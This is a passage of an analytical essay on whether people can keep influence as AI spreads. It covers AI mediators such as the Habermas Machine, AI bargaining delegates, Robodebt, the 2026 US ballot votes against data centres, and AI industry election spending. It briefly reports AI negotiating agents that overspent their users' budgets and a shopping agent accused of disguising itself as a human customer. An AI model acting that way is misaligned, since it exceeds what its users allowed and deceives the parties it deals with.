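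Much of this disagreement is about how much of a disadvantage it is to keep people in charge. One of the paper's defenders imagines two teams of people and AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B does the same, but insists that its people remain in control. The defender expects team A to win, because a team that waits hours for a human decision will lose to one that decides in seconds. The critics ask why team B's people would need to slow anything down, since they could let the AI decide and keep only the final say over its goals and the proceeds.

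Suppose control makes team B lose 1% of its size relative to team A each year. After 50 years it is still about 60% as large. If the loss is 20% a year, it is down to 11% after ten years. Neither side has measured this loss, and it probably varies a great deal. An owner who reviews an AI system's goals once a year gives up very little speed, but she might not understand enough by then to change them.

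### The Habermas Machine

The best-known experiment on using AI to help people agree comes from Google DeepMind. Its researchers named their AI mediator the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people should settle public questions by reasoning together as equals. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the mediator and reports experiments with 5,734 participants.

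1. About five people each wrote down their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model used their opinions to write many possible statements on behalf of the group.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the statements, and the system ran a simulated election to choose the best ones.
4. The members ranked these statements and wrote criticisms of the winner.
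5. The first model wrote revised statements, and the members chose again.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' opinions moved closer together afterwards, with agreement rising by about eight percentage points. This would be like four people changing sides in an evenly divided group of 100. The AI's revised statements gave extra weight to the minority's criticisms rather than simply siding with the majority. Results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly representative of the British population.

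However, the human mediators were ordinary participants, and a trained facilitator might have done better than the AI. The members also never spoke to one another, so an official and a claimant could endorse the same statement and have no more reason than before to trust each other in a dispute. And the system didn't check facts, so a group that wrongly believed officials still overturned refusals could have agreed on a statement that said so.

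A mediator that looks for wide approval may also favour vague statements. Suppose 90% of residents agree that "the city should treat claimants fairly", while 60% agree that an official must be able to overturn any refusal. The mediator would choose the first statement, even though it doesn't require the city to do anything specific. Members could make the statement more specific through their criticisms, if enough of them wanted that.

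Later studies found other weaknesses. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 Germans and found that people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would help run it, and expected the discussion to be worse. People who already liked AI were less put off, so they might be overrepresented in an assembly run with AI's help, which would be a problem if the assembly were deciding whether to limit AI. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested 18 language models on summarising opinions from 3,000 people and found that the models tended to leave out minority positions.

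### Agreeing, telling everyone, and making it stick

Residents who have found a demand they agree on still have to make their agreement common knowledge, and then make the city comply.

A project in Bowling Green, Kentucky, helped make agreement among residents common knowledge. In early 2025 almost 8,000 residents, about a tenth of the population, suggested ideas for the area's future and voted on each other's ideas online. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, supplied AI tools that sorted and summarised the results. At least 80% of those who voted on an idea supported it in more than half of about 3,900 distinct cases. Because the organisers published the results, residents could see how much they agreed. But the participants had volunteered, many ideas were uncontroversial, and the local government didn't have to act on any of them.

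The Saudi experiment gives better evidence that correcting people's beliefs about one another can change what they do. The researchers didn't use AI, though; they needed only an honest count. AI could make it cheaper to collect and sort opinions that people express in their own words, but residents might trust the result less if they suspected that some of the opinions came from machines.

In Taiwan, a discussion supported by AI led to a law. In 2024 the digital ministry invited people by text message to discuss how to stop online scam advertisements, many of which used faked images of celebrities. The 447 people who took part met in small video groups, where an AI tool helped to run and summarise the conversations. They supported making platforms liable for losses from scams in unverified advertisements. That July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that included duties for platforms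 and fines for breaking them. The AI helped people to agree, but they relied on the state for enforcement. The ministry had also asked for their advice and wanted to act on it, whereas the residents in the benefits example would be opposing their own city.

AI has helped people find agreement in controlled experiments, and has helped organisers show people how much they agree. There is no comparable evidence that it helps a group enforce an agreement against an opponent who would rather break it.

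### Delegates that bargain

Kulveit and his co-authors recommend developing AI delegates. These would go further than advisers and negotiate for the people they represent. Kulveit notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, considers AI representatives one of the best approaches. A resident might tell her delegate that she would give £20 to a campaign and attend one meeting if 2,000 others did the same. The delegate would look for people with compatible conditions and commit her once enough had agreed.

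AI delegates could solve an assurance problem. In Granovetter's second crowd, one person acted and nobody followed, because nobody had a threshold of 1. If all 100 people had privately told their delegates their thresholds, the delegates could have worked out that all acting at once would meet everyone's threshold. This calculation doesn't take much intelligence. Crowdfunding sites already collect pledges that take effect only if enough people join. AI would help mostly by finding people who might join and working out conditions that are harder to express as a number.

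Free riding is a harder problem to solve, because a faithful delegate would free ride on its user's behalf. The thousand owners of Hume's meadow, for example, each gain £40 after paying if all of them pay £10. Their delegates could sign a contract that took effect only if every owner signed. Each owner would then gain either £40 or nothing, so signing is clearly better. But if each has an independent 99.9% chance of signing, the chance that all thousand do is only 37%. The contract could instead take effect with 900 signatures. If exactly 900 owners sign, each gains £35 after paying, while the other 100 gain £45 without paying, so every owner would like to be one of the 100. Either contract also needs someone to hold the money or take defaulters to court.

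Companies and governments would have delegates too. Kulveit imagines that individuals now have 60% of the influence, and companies and states have 20% each. Suppose AI then doubles what individuals can do but makes companies and states five times as effective. Individuals' share of influence would fall to 37.5% (120 units out of 320), even though each person could do twice as much as before.

Kulveit expects this gap because an organisation can pay for a stronger model and more computing power. Today a person who sues a large company may face better lawyers than her own, but they are human, and she can sometimes outwit them. A cheap AI assistant might have no chance of outwitting the best model a company can buy. Even if everyone's AI were equally capable, a company could have its systems share information and follow one plan, while the residents' delegates would each serve someone who wanted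 something slightly different. He admits it isn't clear how differences in ability affect bargaining. His group began experiments on this but cut them back to almost nothing for lack of money.

Other researchers have since found some support for his concern. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had AI agents negotiate as buyers and sellers of consumer goods, and found that the choice of model significantly affected the price. Some agents also overspent their users' budgets. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic let Claude models trade real belongings for 69 of its employees, in 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total. Employees with the weaker model got worse terms but didn't seem to notice. If the same happened in politics, residents could get worse terms from the city's delegate and still be satisfied with their own.

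The first adviser a person gets may help her more than the hundredth helps a company, though. A firm that already employs good lawyers might gain little from AI legal advice, while a claimant who has never had a lawyer could learn that she has a right to appeal and send off a well-written appeal the same evening. If a thousand claimants did this without coordinating, the city would face a thousand appeals, and it might respond by using AI to decide them.

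Residents also wouldn't have full control of their delegates, because a company would run the model and could change what the delegates would argue for. Other companies could refuse to deal with the delegates. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose software shopped on Amazon for its users, and accused it of disguising the software as an ordinary customer. Amazon had security reasons to object, but it also makes money from selling products and showing advertising to the people whose agents it wanted to keep out.

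Commenters under *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* suggest two ways to reduce the inequality. One proposes that the government give every citizen an equally powerful AI representative, and that these representatives debate under fixed rules in a kind of parliament. This commenter thinks the government would also have to ban more powerful private AI, since otherwise rich and reckless users would gain an advantage. Another says that AI representatives with shared values might coordinate much better than human negotiators, which would take away some of the companies' advantage. Kulveit himself concludes that people need a state committed to empowering its citizens. But the representatives would then depend on an institution that citizens may be losing control of, so they would be more useful for keeping a government accountable than for restoring accountability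 after it is lost.

### How much time is there?

The case for waiting is stronger if AI spreads slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades. They say that AI methods improve faster than companies can turn them into products, and that people and organisations change how they work more slowly still. Factories took decades to get most of the benefit of electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, and think this gives institutions time to adapt.

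The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming surveyed working-age American adults and found that 54.6% used generative AI in August 2025, up ten percentage points in a year, but that workers used it for only 5.7% of their working hours. These figures suggest that the technology is spreading quickly but had so far taken over little of most people's work. Neither figure measures whether anyone can still overrule the systems. For example, a city could use AI for only 2% of its working hours and still have given up control of every benefits decision.

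Slow automation on average also doesn't protect people who depend on an office that automates early. In 2016 Australia's welfare agency began sending out debt notices automatically, with far less checking by staff. The system, known as Robodebt, used simple arithmetic rather than AI. It spread people's annual income evenly over the year, so it often miscalculated what they had earned in a given fortnight. Recipients complained within months, and volunteers set up a website to collect their stories, which let people see that they weren't the only ones. The government continued the practice until November 2019, when it conceded in court that one such debt was unlawful. In 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million.

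Robodebt supports both sides. People noticed the problem, compared their experiences and eventually won without help from AI. But it took them more than three years, even though the harm was obvious and the agency still had staff who could do the work. People might take longer to notice a slower loss of influence, and by then there might be nobody left who knew how to decide a claim.

Suppose residents need 24 months to notice that nobody can overrule the benefits system, 3 to agree on a demand, 18 to get a law passed, and 12 for the city to hire and train officials. That makes 57 months, which is too long if the benefits office can no longer manage without the system after 48. An AI mediator that produced agreement instantly would save 3 months, which is not enough. An AI adviser that halved the time residents took to notice would save 12, and they would succeed with 3 months to spare. In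 this example, a truthful warning helps far more than a mediator does, but the mediator might matter more in a city where residents notice the problem at once and take years to agree.

AI could also shorten the later stages by drafting the law or helping to train the new officials. But the same progress in AI might let the city automate faster, and better AI assistants won't make a legislature that meets for part of the year meet more often. The residents gain time only if AI speeds up their response more than it speeds up the automation.

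The critic who would postpone most work on the problem assumes that people could still reverse the change once they understood it. Another commenter, who doubts that humans would lose power completely, accepts that some of the conditions protecting them would be difficult to restore. At first, it is fairly cheap for a city to keep the ability to reverse the change. If it had five officials decide a random sample of claims without the system, it would still have people who knew the work, and it would learn how often they disagreed with the system. The longer it waits, the fewer people it will have who can do the job or teach it.

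## What do the campaigns against AI in 2025 and 2026 show?

A city will keep a few officials deciding claims by hand only if somebody pressures it to. Jedlička thinks writers on gradual disempowerment assume too readily that nobody will.

Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario includes only positive feedback, in which a change leads to more of itself, as when companies that profit from automation lobby for laws that allow more of it. It leaves out negative feedback, in which a change provokes something that slows it down, as when a warm room makes a thermostat switch off the boiler. He says the scenario treats people as onlookers. He expects them to form a view of what AI is doing to them, find others who share it, and organise, whether or not that view is accurate. If a firm lays off staff because of bad management but the public blames AI, he thinks the public's belief will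 matter more than the real cause.

In August 2026, Jedlička wrote that the protests were too small to halt the spread of AI but might grow. Three months later, Americans in dozens of towns voted against data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. The campaign behind those votes is a good test of whether people organise, but not of whether they could do so later, because Americans in 2026 still had nearly all of the leverage that AI might take from them.

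### From planning meetings to the ballot

The campaign began when residents objected to particular data center projects at local hearings. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, an early report by a research firm that tracks the opposition, counted 142 groups in 24 states. Over two years, opponents had stopped projects worth $18 billion and delayed others worth $46 billion.

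Opposition to data centers then grew quickly. According to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), it blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active groups had risen from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833. The next quarter was quieter, with 45 projects worth $68 billion and only ten more groups, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). But on one weekend in July, people held 142 protests in 42 states.

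Cancellations then appear to have risen, but trackers disagree about the amount. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) put the investment halted between July and September at $64 billion. Heatmap, an energy and climate news site, counted about $130 billion for the same months and at least $260 billion for the year, according to *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (Random Lengths News, 2026). Heatmap considers its total an undercount because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned cost.

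Public bodies also began to refuse projects in advance. Truthout (2026) reported that more than 500 jurisdictions had approved bans or temporary halts before the November elections. In 2025 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, called his state the "epicenter of AI development," but in 2026 he paused new permits while his Democratic opponent was attacking him over data centres.

Public support had fallen sharply by then. Heatmap found that Americans were roughly evenly split in 2025 on having a data centre near their homes, but that 75% opposed one in August 2026. A University of Massachusetts Amherst survey of 1,000 adults that month found 65% opposed and, according to Truthout, 11% in favour. Majorities of Democrats (76%), independents (67%) and Republicans (52%) opposed data centres, according to the researchers' account in TPM (2026), a news site.

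### What did voters decide?

In April, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed only five local measures for the year. CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026) reported that Monterey Park in California voted 86% to 14% on 2 June to ban data centres. By 3 November, there were 41 more measures to vote on.

*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) gives the count by Ballotpedia, a non-profit that records American elections. Voters sided with limits in 40 of the 41 contests, in 13 of them by rejecting a measure that favoured data centres. Many outlets reported that 40 of the 41 measures had passed, which is not quite right.

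| Decision | Measures | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Approved full bans | 5 | Ohio 3, California 1, Florida 1 |
| Approved partial bans | 12 | Ohio 8, Kansas 3, Maine 1 |
| Approved six-month halts | 3 | Maine |
| Approved rules on zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Ohio 4, Wisconsin 1 |
| Approved non-binding statements of opposition | 2 | Illinois |
| Rejected rezoning, a new land use or a developer's terms | 6 | Ohio 5, Nevada 1 |
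| Rejected non-binding statements of support | 7 | Illinois 5, New Jersey 1, Ohio 1 |
| Rejected an extra review of projects | 1 | North Dakota |

Nine of the 40 decisions against data centres were only advisory, so 31 had legal force.

Other reports put the count at 44 of 47. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, writing for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, used that figure but also wrote that all but one had passed and eight were still uncounted. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports more clearly that 44 places had voted against data centres, one had voted in favour, and two were still counting. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) traces the 44 to a consultancy's tracker and identifies the exception as Harwood, North Dakota, which has fewer than a thousand residents. Ballotpedia also lists Harwood as the exception,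 so the two counts agree on who won but differ in how many measures they include.

The number of states also varies between reports. Truthout says 13, perhaps because it includes votes on other dates. Ballotpedia and National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) both count ten, and The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) names them.

None of Ohio's bans covered the whole state, although TPM's article refers to an "outright ban on data center construction in Ohio." WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) lists 11 bans, each in a single city or village. Eight apply only to data centers above a certain size, usually 25 megawatts, about the power 20,000 American homes use. A proposal for a statewide ban didn't qualify for the 2026 ballot, and its supporters are now aiming for 2027.

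These figures were unofficial when the outlets published them, but few of the results were close. They may still overstate how much Americans agree, because many of the votes were in places where residents were angry enough to demand them. The Ohio bans passed with between 61% and 82% of the vote, while 55% of Ohio adults opposed data centres in their communities in an October poll that FOX 2 Detroit reported.

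### How did opponents overcome free riding and doubt?

According to Olson's theory, a few developers with billions of dollars at stake should have beaten thousands of residents who could each leave the work of opposing them to someone else, but several features of the dispute helped the residents.

A data centre is proposed for a particular site, so nearby residents can tell whom it would affect. Barry Blankenship began organising in Trenton, Ohio, after developers proposed two projects near his home. He could identify the land, the companies and the neighbours who would hear the noise. Residents also expected higher electricity bills, which gave people farther away a reason to care. Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in Florida, told Mother Jones (*Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026) that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on a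 door.

The jurisdictions were also small enough for one person to make a difference. Hafeez reports in *Ohio voters pass charter amendments to ban hyper-scale data centers* that 5,418 people in Pataskala, Ohio, voted for a ban and 1,941 against. At that turnout, 3,680 votes would have been enough to win. A volunteer who persuaded 37 neighbours would have supplied 1% of those votes, but in a statewide vote with four million voters, she would have to persuade 20,000 people to supply the same share.

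Voting also avoids much of what made the Hong Kong march difficult. Someone who has already come to choose a senator can vote on a data centre with almost no extra effort, so she has little reason to free ride. She doesn't need to know how many others will join her, because she votes in private and can't end up protesting alone. The date is fixed, and the published result shows everyone how many people agreed.

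Somebody still had to write the measures and collect signatures, and more than half of the measures began with citizens rather than officials. Free riding could have stopped the campaign at this stage. Conserve Ohio, a volunteer group, reduced the work by helping residents across the state draft measures, and nine communities approved versions of its proposed statewide ban. As in Oliver and Marwell's account of critical mass, a few committed people made it much easier for others to take part. Some of the wider opposition grew out of older organisations, such as Memphis Community Against Pollution, which had challenged the pollution from an xAI data centre.

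People also worked with political opponents. In Ottawa, Kansas, Michael Lewis led the campaign for a ban while running as a Democrat for the state legislature. Truthout reports that his Republican opponent in that race was an ally on the issue. Nick Owens, a lawyer for Conserve Ohio, was a delegate for Donald Trump in 2024, although Trump has called opponents of data centres "backwards and poor." These coalitions had a narrow demand, so their members didn't need to agree on much else.

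Finally, the residents had leverage. A developer needs land, permits, water and electricity. Local governments control some of these, and their officials need votes. In Piqua, Ohio, voters banned large data centres and removed three city commissioners who had approved a project for Meta a year earlier, and voters in Urbana removed their mayor.

### Did the industry's money prevail?

The AI industry spent heavily on the same elections, but on both sides of the argument over regulation. The largest groups were super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light national rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), which reviewed federal filings, reported that the group had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,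 and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. A rival network, Public First, wants stricter rules. Its non-profit arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

The Intercept's analysis of the filings, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, in which parties choose their candidates. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had written New York's AI safety law. HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter, put the spending at about $8.2 million against him and $13.2 million for him. Bores lost by about four points, even though the network supporting him spent more than the one opposing him. But the winner also had the governor's support and $10 million from another super PAC, so the result is weak evidence of what either network's money achieved.

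The networks then became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. By late October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million.

Leading the Future could nevertheless point to a good record. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won seats in Congress, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. But many of the 48 were running in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how misleading such a record can be, using the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC with a similar strategy. Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*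 (White, 2026) reports that the crypto and AI groups together had backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races called.

Those losses came in a very good year for Democrats, so AI was only one possible cause. In the University of Massachusetts survey, opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers accounted for party and ideology. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But voters in a Wisconsin poll ranked data centres below the cost of living, immigration and the economy among their concerns, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

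The local measures are a better test of whether spending can overcome opposition from a larger number of people, because each was a direct vote on data centres. A campaign group, Data Center Resistance, claims that technology companies and their allies outspent residents by about 100 to 1. Even if the true ratio was 10 to 1, the side that spent more lost in almost every town.

Money may work better in Congress, where the industry mostly needs to block laws. A bill usually needs the support of 60 of the 100 senators, so 41 can block it. But donations don't guarantee a politician's support. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose.

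### What were people defending?

Few opponents of data centres seem to have been thinking about gradual disempowerment. When the University of Massachusetts researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned environmental harm, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Another 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry, which comes closest, but the respondent the researchers quote from this group asked for AI to be "proven safe." Angela Huffman, who helped organise the opposition in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, says she doesn't oppose AI in general.

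Companies and politicians could therefore meet many of these complaints without giving people more influence over AI. Amazon promised cleaner backup generators and more information about its water use. Days before the election, Trump called on AI companies to pay a "dividend" to the communities where they build. If residents accepted, they would have more money but could no longer use their consent to construction as leverage.

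But many opponents also objected that they had no say. Lewis complained that officials in Ottawa had negotiated everything "behind closed doors" before approving the project, and activists elsewhere attacked the non-disclosure agreements that officials had signed with technology companies. Some of the measures now give the public a vote. Grove City, Ohio, must hold a citywide vote on any development above a certain size, and one of the Kansas bans lasts ten years unless voters reverse it. Google has said it will stop asking officials for non-disclosure agreements.

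These are real gains in human influence over land, water and power, and Grove City's gain will outlast the dispute that led to it. But the gains don't extend to what the computers do. Piqua's voters banned large data centres, but the city could still buy an AI system that runs in Texas and let it decide who gets help with the rent.

### Would fewer data centres mean less automation?

The campaign could still slow the replacement of people if it made computing scarce enough. This depends on how much construction it stops, rather than moves or delays, and on how much employers care about the price of computing.

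Companies have kept building quickly. The largest companies planned to spend about $745 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, and Heatmap later put the expected total above $800 billion. Developers would have spent the $260 billion for cancelled projects over several years, so comparing it with one year's spending makes the cancellations look larger than they are. Truthout reports that planned or unfinished projects would use nearly 350 gigawatts, seven times as much as American data centres use now. Developers would probably not have built all of these projects anyway. Some propose several sites when they need only one, so a cancelled project doesn't always mean one fewer data centre.

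Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* gives a much lower estimate of the effect. It counts more than 300 local bans but only three delayed developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expect to open 38 gigawatts by 2027. The count of three delays is hard to reconcile with the dozens of blocked projects the trackers list. It may leave out projects whose developers withdrew before a ban passed, in which case it understates what opponents achieved.

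Most projects that already have permits will go ahead, since state laws often protect existing approvals. Analysts told Reuters that developers might take other projects to different states. OpenAI and Anthropic are also looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, some of which would fit under the usual Ohio limit. Limits on new construction can benefit the owners of existing data centres, who face less competition and may be able to charge higher rents.

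Developers find it harder to move as the restricted area grows. Texas accounts for about a quarter of the American capacity due to open by 2030, and its voters replaced Abbott with Gina Hinojosa, who had promised an immediate statewide moratorium. If she keeps that promise and other large states follow, developers will have fewer places to build in the United States, though they could still go abroad.

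Even a real shortage might not lead many employers to keep staff. If the city pays £20,000 a year for the computing behind its benefits system and saves £400,000 in wages, it would still be £360,000 better off if the price of computing doubled. The shortage would matter more for uses of AI that barely pay for themselves, and it could slow the training of new models. The growth in AI use that Bick, Blandin and Deming found came before most of the cancellations, so it doesn't show whether any of this is happening.

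The data-centre campaign is therefore the kind of negative feedback that Jedlička says the scenarios leave out. More construction led to more opposition, which stopped some of the construction. But so far the campaign has mainly affected where companies build data centres, whereas Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about who makes decisions.

### Campaigns against AI itself

Campaigns against AI itself have made more relevant demands but had less leverage. PauseAI, founded in 2023, wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful systems until they can be made safe. About 60 people joined its protest outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025. That September, a few activists went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and DeepMind's in London. The protesters gave up a great deal but had nothing the companies needed, and neither company stopped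 developing more capable models.

Petitions attract more people because signing is easy. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. More than 100,000 people signed, including leading AI scientists, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. In a poll for the institute, 64% of Americans said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe.

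A comparison with the local votes suggests that the main difference was supporters' power to force a decision, rather than breadth of support. Slade and colleagues report that 77% of 265,967 votes on the local measures, or about 205,000, favoured restrictions. The petition had at least half as many signatures and an alliance just as odd. But no single government can ban superintelligence everywhere, and the signatories were too scattered to remove any official who ignored them. The voters against data centres were concentrated in places where a few thousand people could make a binding decision. The petition did show people how many others were worried, as did the letter from AI companies' employees in July 2026.

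Campaigners have turned worry about AI into legal duties mainly through state laws. California's 2025 law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York's law is similar. Like the companies' own pauses, these laws address dangerous models more than the replacement of people.

Colorado's law came closest to protecting the residents in the benefits example. The version the legislature passed in 2024 would have let people appeal if they were refused a job, a loan or an essential government service because of an AI system, with a person reviewing the decision if technically feasible. Businesses objected, and in 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start. The companies knew what the law would cost them, but most of the people it would have protected didn't yet know that they would want to appeal, which made them hard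 to organise.

The industry has found it harder to stop states from acting at all. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have kept states from enforcing their own AI rules for up to ten years. State officials from both parties had fought it. Unlike most citizens, they had a clear power to lose and already had organisations to defend it. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who helped write the Colorado and California laws, won seats in Congress in November 2026 with Public First's support.

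In Britain, the most effective campaign over AI came from copyright owners defending their property. In December 2024 the government began consulting on a plan to let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless its owners opted out. Writers, musicians and publishers already had unions and trade bodies, and the consultation gave them a deadline. More than 1,000 musicians released a nearly silent album in protest, and only about 3% of those who answered the consultation online supported the government's plan. The campaigners failed to get a duty to disclose training material into the data law that Parliament passed in June 2025, but by March 2026 the government had dropped its preference for the opt-out.

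Like the American campaign, this one had a known opponent, existing organisations and a fixed date. But it was also about something AI companies need from people. If companies must ask permission to use a song or novel, its owner can refuse or set conditions. One novelist's refusal would hardly affect a model trained on millions of books, so authors would have to bargain together, much as Hollywood's writers did when they went on strike.
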